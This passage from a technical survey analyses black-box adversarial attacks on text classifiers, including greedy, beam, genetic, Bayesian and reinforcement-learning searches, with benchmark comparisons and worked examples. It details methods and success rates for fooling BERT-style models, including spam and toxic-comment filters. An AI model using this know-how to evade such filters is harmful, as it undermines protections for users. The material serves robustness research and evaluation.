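Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics are enough, and that the usual benchmark is too easy to attack and its constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. The evidence that the constraints are too strict is convincing. In the surrogate embedding, which has 65,713 words, a word has on average 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Words that have any such neighbours average 2.63, so only about 27% of the vocabulary has a substitute, before the other constraints remove some.

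DiscreteZOO samples up to ten neighbours in this setting, so it has usually tried every allowed substitute before it calculates a direction. Its success rate on Movie Reviews was identical in three runs, although the attack is random. It had the highest success rate on SNLI, 21.2% compared with 20.1% for beam search, but with so few substitutes to choose from, the estimated gradient can hardly explain the difference.

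The results without constraints support the conclusion less well. Repeated random sampling reached 98.7% with 16 queries, while DiscreteZOO reached 97.9% with 119, but random sampling changed more than twice as many words. In a 20-word review, random sampling would change seven or eight words, DiscreteZOO three or four, and greedy search about two. Random sampling can also replace the same word several times, which the other attacks can't, so the final word may mean something very different from the original. A review with a third of its words replaced may actually have become negative, in which case the model made no mistake. Random sampling is the best choice only for an attacker who pays for queries and doesn't care how much the text changes.

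Relaxed constraints provide the most informative test because they give attackers real choices without allowing just any word. Beam search succeeded on 90.2% of the reviews, 26 percentage points more than repeated random sampling. It also beat greedy search by almost six points, which suggests that combinations of changes matter, but it used more than four times as many queries. On SNLI, beam search beat greedy search by only one point and repeated random sampling by about six. These results, from the paper's appendix, count against the claim that simple heuristics are enough.

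Estimating gradients is also a poor use of queries when an attacker can try all the allowed substitutes for a word. The word-ranking attack orders words in the same way as DiscreteZOO, but then tries every allowed substitute instead of sampling some and following an estimated gradient. Under relaxed constraints on Movie Reviews, the two attacks needed almost the same number of queries, but word ranking succeeded on 78.2% of the reviews and DiscreteZOO on 60.5%. On SNLI, word ranking succeeded on 88.1% of examples with 40 queries, and DiscreteZOO on 81.7% with 37.

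Guo and colleagues describe two later attacks, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, that estimate gradients in an embedding using only the victim model's labels. They add that these estimates take many queries.

### A policy gradient works on symbols

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of small steps by adjusting the probability that the attacker picks each symbol, instead of the input itself. These probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and the log-derivative identity gives the gradient of the expected reward even when the samples are discrete.

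Suppose a word has several substitutes. The policy gives each one a number $\theta_j$, called a logit, and picks substitute $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\theta_i}}.$$

If substitute $j$ lowers the victim's score by $r_j$, the expected fall is $J = \sum_j p_j r_j$. The derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to $\theta_j$ is $1 - p_j$ when $i = j$ and $-p_j$ otherwise, so the identity gives

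$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_j} = p_j r_j - p_j \sum_i p_i r_i = p_j\,(r_j - J).$$

Logits therefore rise for substitutes that do better than average and fall for the rest. Take three equally likely substitutes that lower the score by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.02. The average fall is 0.14, and the gradients are

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.10 - 0.14) = -0.013, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30 - 0.14) = 0.053, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(0.02 - 0.14) = -0.040.$$

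One update with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of choosing the second substitute from 33.3% to 35.1%. But computing this gradient requires all three scores, which already show that the second substitute is the best. For a single word with a short list of substitutes, trying them all takes less work than learning which to choose. MedAttacker follows this logic by using its policy to choose which codes to change, then testing every substitute for the chosen code.

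Learning is more promising for combinations, since there are too many to test. It can also find pairs that a greedy attack misses. Suppose the attacker replaces two of the three words in the film review at random. On average, the score falls by 0.26 when the pair includes "clever", by 0.265 when it includes "superb", and by only 0.125 when it includes "laughed". A policy that learns from complete pairs would therefore learn to replace "clever" and "superb", whereas a greedy attack starts with "laughed".

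The review has only three pairs, so testing them all would again take fewer queries. In the patient record with 85 codes, a random choice of five includes a particular pair about once in 357 attempts. If only one of the ten substitutes works for each code, the right combination comes up about once in 35,700 attempts. Until that combination comes up, the policy learns about the pair only if each change also helps on its own, in which case a greedy attack would probably find the pair too. A policy is most useful between these extremes, where good combinations are common enough to turn up by chance but hard to find one change at a time.

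Bandit methods offer a simpler way to learn which features to change. FEAT, the attack by Bao and colleagues, scores each feature by its average reward so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, then changes the feature with the highest score. A feature's reward depends on what else has changed, so FEAT resets its averages every few rounds. It also uses the victim model's gradient to shortlist features, which a black-box attacker couldn't do.

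### When is a greedy attack good enough?

Greedy methods are also guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best value in attacks on text and codes if the victim's score is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Lei and colleagues treat an attack as choosing a set $S$ of positions, and define $f(S)$ as the highest target-label score the attacker can get by changing only those positions. Adding a position never lowers $f$, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. This makes $f$ monotone, so the guarantee only requires that $f$ also be submodular.

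To see where the guarantee comes from, let $S^*$ be the best set of $m$ positions and $S$ the set chosen so far. Then

$$f(S^*) - f(S) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S^*} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big] \;\le\; m \cdot \max_i \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because adding the best positions together can't gain more than the sum of their separate gains. Some position therefore closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap, and the greedy method picks the position that closes the most. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the gap is left, which is less than $1/e$. For five changes, this bound is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so the greedy method achieves at least 67% of the best possible gain.

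The guarantee applies to the score, not the label. If the best five changes lower the probability of the true class from 0.90 to 0.40, 67% of that fall only brings it to about 0.56, and a two-class classifier still gives the right answer. The guarantee also assumes that the attack reconsiders its earlier replacements at every step, because $f(S)$ is the best score for the whole set. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, note that the computation this requires grows quickly. On the patient record, combining each new change with every subset of the earlier ones would take about 26,000 queries instead of 4,150.

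Lei and colleagues prove that two kinds of text classifier are submodular under narrow conditions. One is a convolutional network that reads text in non-overlapping windows, has no negative weights in its output layer, and has no softmax, the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities. The proof also assumes that the attacker only uses replacements that raise the response of every filter. This network has diminishing returns because each filter outputs only its strongest response, so a second strong window adds little to the first. The other is a recurrent network, which reads words in order, with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function. The recurrent model in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it.

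Real networks can easily violate submodularity. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ outputs 0 if only one of its inputs is 1, but 1 if both are, so the second change has a larger effect than the first. The softmax can produce the same pattern even if the changes don't interact inside the network. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.993, and each of two changes lowers the log-odds by 2.5. The first lowers the probability to 0.924 and the second to 0.500, so the first looks almost useless although both contribute equally. Measuring the effect in log-odds removes this distortion, but not the interactions between hidden units.

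Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to models that are only approximately submodular. They measure the departure with the submodularity ratio,

$$\gamma = \min_{S, A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \big[f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S)\big]}{f(S \cup A) - f(S)},$$

which compares the separate gains from a set of changes $A$ with their joint gain. The greedy method then achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value. In the film review, "clever" and "superb" gain 0.02 and 0.03 separately but 0.40 together, so the ratio is at most 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 and the guarantee falls to 12% or less. The greedy attack in the example actually achieved about a third of the best fall.

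They also criticise Lei and colleagues for relying on positive weights, a restriction that can make a model less accurate. To test this, they trained recurrent networks with and without the restriction, one pair on records of computer intrusions and the other on patient records with 4,130 diagnosis codes. The restriction reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on the intrusion records but only from 93.2% to 93.0% on the patient records. It also made the models easier to attack, reducing the average number of changes a white-box greedy attack needed from 2.12 to 1.01 on the intrusion records and from 2.06 to 1.64 on the patient records. Lower accuracy might explain this for the intrusion model, but accuracy barely changed on the patient records, so the restriction itself probably contributed.

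But these experiments can't show how well greedy search handles combinations of changes. When Wang and colleagues ran the full greedy search for up to an hour, it fooled both ordinary models with an average of 1.00 changes. It could replace an intrusion step with any of 1,103 actions, or add or remove any diagnosis code at any visit, so it nearly always found a single change that was enough.

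## How do score-based attacks choose which words to change?

A greedy attack on text tests all the available substitutes again before each change. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, that takes about $WT$ queries every time. Most score-based attacks save queries by deciding at the start which words to change first:

1. Rank the words by saliency score, the fall in the model's score for the true label when the attacker deletes a word or masks it with a placeholder.
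2. Go down the ranking and replace one word at a time, until the label flips or no words are left.

Ranking the words takes $W$ queries, and testing replacements takes at most $WT$ more. For a review with $W = 150$ words and $T = 10$ substitutes per word, the total is at most 1,650 queries, while greedy search would need 1,500 to choose its first change.

### From misspellings to synonyms

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) set out this pattern in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, with an attack called DeepWordBug. In its simplest version, the attack ranks words by masking each in turn with the placeholder for unknown words. It then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter, so that "Computer" might become "Comptuer". A model that looks words up in a fixed dictionary treats a misspelled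 word as unknown, so masking a word shows the attacker what misspelling it will do. On average, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by 68% on a word-level recurrent network and by 48% on a character-level convolutional network.

A spell checker in front of the classifier would undo most of these changes, so Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, use only real words in their attack, PWWS. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database. For a name, it also considers another name of the same type, such as a different place, that is common in texts from other classes. It has no further automatic check on meaning.

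PWWS tests every substitute for word $i$ in the original text and records the largest fall in the true label's probability, $\Delta P_i^*$. It then combines this with the saliency score $S_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\, \Delta P_i^*.$$

The attack replaces words in descending order of $H_i$. Saliency has less influence on this order than the method's name suggests. A word with a saliency score of 0.30 gets only $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ times the weight of one with a score of zero, so the order depends mostly on how well the actual substitutes work.

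TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by deleting them. If a deletion flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's saliency. It skips common words such as "the", and takes up to 50 substitutes per word from an embedding designed to keep synonyms close together. Each substitute must have the same part of speech as the original, and a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, must rate the altered text as similar enough. (In the pseudocode, this check compares the new text with the previous altered version and not with the original, so the meaning could drift a little with every change.)

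TextFooler tests substitutes in the text with its earlier changes included, while PWWS chooses all its substitutes before changing any words. Neither attack updates its word ranking after a change.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 166 queries per review and 16.7% of the words changed. They also compare it with TextBugger, which changes both characters and words. Against a recurrent network on longer reviews, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and TextBugger 86.7%. Because the two attacks used different kinds of change, this comparison can't show which chooses its words better. *TextBugger* (2018) reports successful attacks on commercial text services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and a user study in which the changes had little effect on readers' understanding.

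### Two words that hide each other

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The dull, tedious plot wastes a good cast" a probability of 0.96 for "negative". The attacker deletes each word in turn, skipping "the" and "a", and also tests one substitute for each:

| Word | Score after deletion | Saliency | Substitute | Fall in score with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.84 | 0.12 | squanders | 0.04 |
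| plot | 0.93 | 0.03 | storyline | 0.07 |
| tedious | 0.94 | 0.02 | slow | 0.01 |
| dull | 0.95 | 0.01 | drab | 0.01 |
| cast | 0.96 | 0.00 | actors | 0.00 |
| good | 0.98 | −0.02 | decent | −0.01 |

TextFooler would start with "wastes" and PWWS with "plot", because the higher saliency of "wastes" multiplies its PWWS score by only $e^{0.12 - 0.03} \approx 1.09$, and $1.09 \times 0.04$ is less than 0.07.

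Both attacks rank "tedious" and "dull" lower, because either word alone is enough for the model to classify the review as bad. If the attacker deletes both, the score drops to 0.45 and the label flips. Suppose replacing them with "slow" and "drab" does the same. An attack limited to changing two words then fails with either ranking. Without that limit, it eventually changes both words, but only after changing "plot" and "wastes" unnecessarily.

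Another of DeepWordBug's ranking rules does better here. It measures how much each word adds to the score of the text before it and to the score of the text after it, then sums the two, with an adjustable weight on the second. Suppose the model scores "The" at 0.50, "The dull" at 0.85 and "The dull, tedious" at 0.90. Then "dull" adds 0.35 to the text before it, while "tedious" adds only 0.05. But "tedious plot wastes a good cast" scores 0.95 and "plot wastes a good cast" scores 0.45, so "tedious" adds 0.50 to the text after it. Each word gets a high score in one direction because the text on that side doesn't contain the other word.

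This rule fails when a text has three redundant words, since the middle one always has another beside it. It also takes about twice as many queries as deletion. Gao and colleagues note that a recurrent network calculates all the forward scores in one pass, but a black-box attacker sees only the final output and would have to send every partial text separately.

### Does the order matter?

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by changing the same share of words, but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy on the film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack. On news articles, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

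Ren and colleagues found almost no benefit from ranking words by saliency. Against a convolutional network on long film reviews, changing words in reading order reduced accuracy to 10.0%, and changing them in order of saliency reduced it to 9.6%. Against a character-level network on news articles, reading order reduced accuracy more than saliency did.

These results are compatible because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changed words, while Ren and colleagues let each attack continue until it succeeded. An attack without that limit can make up for a poor order by changing more words. Even so, ordering words by saliency barely reduced the share of words changed in the film reviews, from 15.1% in reading order to 14.4%. PWWS changed 3.8% and reduced accuracy to 5.5%. Knowing which words have an effective substitute was far more useful here than knowing which words the model relies on,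 but PWWS has to test every substitute to identify them.

### Searching for combinations

An attacker who suspects that words interact can use beam search, which keeps several altered texts after each round. In the example, a beam of eight keeps all six texts with one substitute, so the next round covers all 15 pairs, including "slow" and "drab". But in a long review with hundreds of possible first changes, a change that lowers the score by 0.01 would probably not make the top eight.

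Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. In each generation it combines pairs of them, favouring those with better scores, and then changes a random word in each result. If one text contains "slow" and another contains "drab", their offspring can inherit both. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but each text takes words from its own best version so far and from the best text in the swarm.

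In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared these searches using the same substitutes and checks. The table shows their results against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 of the much shorter Movie Reviews, with substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The query averages cover only successful attacks, and the share of words changed covers only reviews that every search flipped.

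| Search | Yelp: success, queries | Yelp: words changed | Movie Reviews: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3%, 279 | 7.5% | 48.8%, 49 |
| Ranking by deletion | 91.9%, 364 | 5.1% | 53.6%, 59 |
| PWWS ranking | 95.1%, 1,300 | 3.1% | 73.6%, 205 |
| Greedy | 93.2%, 3,668 | 2.5% | 78.6%, 214 |
| Beam, width 8 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 2.4% | 81.2%, 632 |
| Genetic | 89.3%, 11,015 | 4.2% | 80.0%, 1,670 |
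| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 | 6.1% | 82.4%, 2,039 |

On the long Yelp reviews, ranking by deletion succeeds almost as often as greedy search and uses a tenth as many queries, but it changes twice as many words, as it did in the example. On the short reviews, its success rate is 25 percentage points lower than greedy search's. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking words for long texts and beam search for texts of one or two sentences.

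Ranking words can waste queries when there are few substitutes, because the attacker tests words it can't replace. On pairs of short sentences, with strict limits on similarity, greedy search averaged 7 queries, while the deletion ranking averaged 22 and succeeded slightly less often.

Beam search and particle swarms gain only a few points over greedy search in this table, and they need many more queries. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on these models may be approximately submodular, in which case greedy search should do well. But with WordNet substitutes on the Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded on 63.2%, beam search on 67.3% and the particle swarm on 74.9%. The swarm needed 28,971 queries, which is hardly practical, but it found many combinations that greedy search missed. The comparison may understate what population searches can do, because no search was allowed to change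 the same word twice.

### Learning the ranking during the attack

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, object that ranking attacks fix each word's importance in advance and change each word at most once. If each of the six words in the example has one substitute, a ranking attack considers seven of the $2^6 = 64$ possible texts, including the original.

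The BBA attack uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function in few evaluations. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the texts tried so far. For any untried text, the Gaussian process predicts the margin by which a wrong label beats the true one and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. BBA then queries the target model with the texts that have the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. A text's expected improvement can be high because its predicted margin is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

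These predictions depend on how similar two texts $s$ and $s'$ are, which BBA measures as

$$K(s, s') = \sigma_f^2 \prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w_i']}{\beta_i}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is an overall scale, and the indicator is 1 if the texts have different words at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $\beta_i = 10$, a different word at that position multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the model predicts nearly the same margin for both texts. With $\beta_i = 0.5$, the factor is 0.14. BBA estimates each $\beta_i$ from the scores it has received, so it keeps learning which positions matter as the attack goes on.

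Long texts have too many combinations of word changes to explore together, so BBA works on one block of neighbouring words at a time. Because the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of texts, BBA fits it to a varied selection of past queries. It still begins by deleting each block in turn to see which matters most, but this takes far fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

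Within a block, BBA looks at texts that differ by one word from the best text so far, and may change a word again or restore the original. Once the label flips, it looks for texts with fewer changes that still flip the label. In the example, it could replace "plot", "tedious" and "dull", and then put "plot" back.

Lee and colleagues compared BBA with several earlier attacks, each time using the same substitute words as the earlier attack. These are the results for BERT on 500 news articles. The success rates count only articles that BERT classified correctly before the attack, and the query averages include failed attacks.

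| Substitutes from | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 18.3% | 367 |
| | BBA | 77.4% | 17.8% | 217 |
| Embedding | TextFooler | 84.7% | 24.9% | 346 |
| | BBA | 96.0% | 18.9% | 154 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 67.2% | 21.2% | 65,860 |
| | BBA | 70.8% | 15.5% | 5,176 |

BBA did better on every measure. On the 262 articles that both PWWS and BBA flipped, PWWS averaged 311 queries and BBA 154, so the difference in queries isn't an effect of averaging over different articles. On long film reviews, BBA and the particle swarm both succeeded every time, but the swarm averaged 113,343 queries and BBA 352.

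BBA still uses many of its queries to restore words. Without that step, it averaged 124 queries instead of 217 on the news articles, and 25 instead of 94 on the Movie Reviews. An attacker who doesn't mind a few extra changes could skip this step.

Ranking words with fewer queries narrows the gap with BBA but doesn't close it. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) ranks words partly with an attention model trained on other data, which requires no queries to the victim model. In Lee and colleagues' test on Yelp reviews with WordNet substitutes, this attack succeeded 92.6% of the time with 389 queries, while BBA succeeded 98.8% of the time with 271.

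BBA also works on sequences other than text, since only its list of substitutes depends on language. It was tested on networks that classify proteins, which are sequences of amino acids. In the simplest of three tasks, it succeeded on 99.8% of proteins with 285 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 83.8% with 619.

### Does the altered text keep its meaning?

All these success rates rest on the assumption that changing the words leaves the correct label unchanged. Jin and colleagues tested this with 100 altered film reviews, and readers gave the altered and original versions the same label 92% of the time. Readers also rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 on average, where 1 means similar and 0 means dissimilar. For 100 altered sentence pairs, the labels agreed 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues had workers classify long film reviews before and after PWWS changed them. The workers'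 accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on reviews altered to fool one model, and from 93% to 88% on reviews altered to fool another.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They argue that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match, so they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum. In one text, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

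They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, TFAdjusted. It rejects any change that adds a grammatical error, and requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the sentences. (Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's own threshold for words as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give 0.7.) People now mostly agreed that the texts kept their meaning, but few attacks succeeded:

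| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5): TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Success rate: TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the success rate on Movie Reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point.

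The checks on substitute words also had a much larger effect on success than the search method. On Movie Reviews, TextFooler's ranking succeeded on 91.1% under its own checks (a figure from a separate run) and 10.6% under the strict ones. Genetic search reached 95.0% and 12.0% under the same two sets of checks. It used 3,226 and 4,432 queries, compared with 77 and 27 for the ranking. The ranking is the weaker search, and the higher success that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler than for the genetic attack came from looser checks. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the checks are also reported, and a new attack must use the same checks as its rivals before its success can be credited to its search.

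Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. TFAdjusted's low success rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because strict thresholds reject good substitutes along with bad ones. Many examples can also be valid even when the average rating is low. If half of TextFooler's successes on Movie Reviews preserved the meaning, its valid success rate would still be about 43%, four times that of TFAdjusted.

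A test of a classifier also doesn't require the altered text to keep its meaning, as long as people would still give it the same label. If "a riveting thriller" becomes "a gripping comedy", the meaning has changed, but the review is still positive and a model that calls it negative has made a mistake. In the small studies by Jin and by Ren, people usually did give the altered text the same label. A high similarity rating doesn't guarantee this. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), crowdworkers rated 50 altered reviews from each of three attacks. They found TextFooler's the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but the paper's own attack was better at preserving the sentiment.

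## Does a trained policy choose changes to text, graphs and files better than a ranking does?

A ranking attack starts over with each text, even after attacking a thousand similar reviews. A trained policy could apply what it learned from earlier texts to the next one, and the same idea applies to graphs, program files and network packets.

Few studies do all three things needed to show that learning helps. A study has to compare the policy with a random or greedy attack that can make the same changes, and test the policy on inputs it wasn't trained on. It also has to count the queries used for training, because the policy may never save that many.

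### Learning within one sentence

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, argue that greedy and genetic attacks waste queries because they follow fixed rules and learn nothing from earlier attempts. Their score-based attack keeps two kinds of probabilities for a sentence of $m$ words: one for choosing each word, initially $1/m$, and one for choosing each of its $n_i$ substitutes, initially $1/n_i$. It repeats these steps:

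1. Draw up to 25% of the words, without repeats, from the word probabilities.
2. Draw one substitute for each of these words.
3. Make the replacements one after another, querying the victim model after each. Stop if the label flips.
4. Otherwise, update both sets of probabilities with REINFORCE, restore the original sentence and start again.

The state is the sentence as altered so far, though the probabilities don't depend on it within a round. The reward after replacement $t$ is the total fall in the true label's score since the original sentence:

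$$r_t = p_y(x) - p_y(x_t).$$

Because the reward covers all the replacements so far, it can credit a pair of words that only work together. In the film review, replacing "clever" lowers the score by 0.02, and replacing both "clever" and "superb" lowers it by 0.40. If the attack replaces "clever", then "superb", then a neutral word with no effect, the rewards are 0.02, 0.40 and 0.40. With the discount factor of 0.4 that Zang and colleagues use, the returns are 0.244 for "clever", 0.56 for "superb" and 0.40 for the neutral word. "Clever" gets far more credit than its own 0.02, but the neutral word gets even more just because it comes last, though this would even out over many rounds.

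The attack rarely has many rounds, though. In a 20-word sentence, each round changes five words and takes five queries, so 84 queries (the average in one of the tests) allow about 17 rounds. With ten substitutes per word, there are 200 possible replacements, and 17 rounds cover fewer than half of them. The attack tries each word about four times, which is enough to learn something about the words but very little about their substitutes.

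Zang and colleagues gave their attack the same substitutes as each of three rivals and limited every attack to 1,000 queries. These are the mean numbers of queries:

| Substitutes from | Attack | Film reviews, ALBERT | News, XLNet | Sentence pairs, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Genetic | 366 | 640 | 228 |
| | Learned | 84 | 78 | 48 |
| WordNet | PWWS | 101 | 173 | 86 |
| | Learned | 93 | 153 | 47 |
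| HowNet | Particle swarm | 178 | 212 | 72 |
| | Learned | 81 | 93 | 39 |

They also measured success rates under several query limits and report that their attack had the highest rate against every model. Against a commercial sentiment service that charged about $0.20 per hundred queries, their attack averaged 58 queries per sentence and PWWS averaged 100. Their attack therefore saved about eight cents per sentence.

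The large savings are over population searches, which use many queries. PWWS, the only ranking attack in the comparison, needed just 9% more queries than the trained policy on the film reviews and 13% more on the news, but 80% more on the sentence pairs. Even these gaps may not come from learning. PWWS tests every word and substitute before it changes anything, whereas an attack that draws replacements at random can succeed in its first round. Zang and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is the trained attack with its probabilities fixed at their initial values. Repeated random sampling needed few queries in the tests by Berger and colleagues, so this control might too.

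### Starting from another model's policy

The score-based attack discards its probabilities after each sentence, so it learns only from the "attack history" of that sentence. Zang and colleagues also built a label-only version that carries a policy over. They first trained the policy with scores from their own BERT model, then used it as the starting point for attacks on the victim model.

To choose changes better than a ranking does, a trained policy needs to work on new sentences. A small network on top of a frozen BERT predicts which words to change, and each word in the vocabulary has the same substitute probabilities wherever it occurs. During the attack on the victim model, every failed replacement earns a reward of −1, so the attack learns to avoid replacements that have already failed but not which of them came close to succeeding.

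With embedding substitutes, the label-only version of the learned attack averaged 55 queries on news articles, compared with 557 for a genetic attack that also saw only labels. The genetic attack is a weak baseline here because its search relies on comparing scores. The learned attack's label-only and score-based versions were both tested on the three local models with two substitute sets. The label-only version used fewer queries in five of the six cases, even though it got less information from each query.

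The pretrained policy may explain this, but the averages might also cover different sentences. Zang and colleagues say in a footnote that starting the score-based attack from a pretrained policy took extra time and brought only a marginal gain. If that is right, knowledge from earlier sentences helps little once the attacker has scores for the current one. They also state that a label-only attack without pretraining would perform poorly, but give no figures.

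### One policy for a whole collection of texts

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains a policy to change words across a whole collection of texts at once. The attack first calculates a saliency score for each frequent word, averaged over all the texts that contain it. The resulting list of important words is the state. Each action selects a word, a type of change and a replacement, and the attack makes that change in every text that contains the word and hasn't yet fooled the model. If "deal" is on the list, for example, one action can alter hundreds of emails.

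The agent learns with PPO and receives a reward for lowering the model's scores. Once a text fools the model, the reward also rises with the text's similarity to the original and falls with spelling errors, grammatical errors and the share of words changed. The attack can't change addresses or names, because altering a web address in a spam email could break the link.

On texts that the policy hadn't seen during training, Sabir and colleagues obtained these success rates:

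| Texts | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam) | 31.8% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Tweets (spam) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 64.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 46.2% | 39.3% | 50.4% |
| Toxic comments | 30.2% | 16.1% | 34.0% |

The success rates on the training texts were similar, so the policy generalises. TextBugger succeeded most often but changed 21% to 39% of the words, compared with 6% to 13% for ReinforceBug. TextFooler's changes were closer in size to ReinforceBug's. On average, ReinforceBug's success rate is about eight percentage points higher than TextFooler's here and seven points higher on the training texts, although Sabir and colleagues report that it is 10% more successful on average.

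The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trained policy, because ReinforceBug can misspell words, add words and rewrite numbers, whereas TextFooler can only substitute synonyms. A random choice among ReinforceBug's actions might also beat TextFooler. ReinforceBug took 37% to 50% less time than TextFooler on the unseen texts, but this time excludes training and includes language checks as well as queries. Much of the saving probably comes from reusing one list of important words instead of ranking the words in each new text. That list is also a ranking, and an attacker could reuse it without training a policy.

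### Writing the altered text

A policy can write new text instead of picking from a list of substitutes. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained a network that reads a text and writes an altered version word by word, or letter by letter where it introduces a misspelling. The network can therefore rephrase a passage rather than only replace words in it.

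They first trained the generator on five million pairs of texts, made up of paraphrases and artificial misspellings. This teaches it to alter text but not to fool anyone. They then used self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE in which the generator's own best guess supplies the baseline. For each input, it writes one text $y'$ by sampling words at random and another, $\hat{y}$, by always taking the most probable word. The update is proportional to

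$$\big(r(y') - r(\hat{y})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y').$$

(The paper's formula has $\hat{y}$ in the logarithm, which would reinforce the worse text and is presumably a misprint.) The reward is

$$r = (1 - p_y) + 0.5\, R_S + 0.25\, R_L,$$

where $p_y$ is the victim's probability for the true label, $R_S$ measures similarity in meaning and $R_L$ similarity in spelling.

On long film reviews, the generator reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 90.0% to about 56% before reinforcement learning and to 18.5% after it. DeepWordBug, the ranking attack that misspells words, reduced accuracy to 28.1%. The three attacks had the same order of effectiveness on news articles. For 100 successful examples, readers' labels matched the original labels 94.6% of the time, but readers rated the examples' similarity to the original texts at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

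Reinforcement learning clearly improved this generator, since the network was the same before and after. The evidence that the generator beats a ranking is weaker. The two attacks made different kinds of changes, with no common limit on those changes, and the random attack in the comparison seems to have altered only one word. Vijayaraghavan and Roy report no query counts. Once trained, the generator can produce an altered text without querying the victim, whereas DeepWordBug has to score every word. However, training the generator required the victim's scores for many sampled texts.

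### Choosing an edge in two steps

A graph is a set of nodes linked by edges, such as people linked by friendships or papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node or a whole graph by combining information from neighbouring nodes, and an attacker adds or deletes edges to make it misclassify.

Choosing an edge directly means comparing every pair of nodes. A graph with $V$ nodes has $V(V-1)/2$ pairs, or 4,950 for 100 nodes. RL-S2V, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), chooses one end of the edge and then the other, so it compares 100 nodes and then the remaining 99. The number of comparisons therefore grows with $V$ instead of $V^2$. For 10,000 nodes, it is about 20,000 instead of about 50 million.

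The attack uses Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the final reward of each choice, assuming the best choices afterwards. RL-S2V has one such function for each end of the edge:

$$Q_1(s, a) = \max_b Q_2(s, a, b).$$

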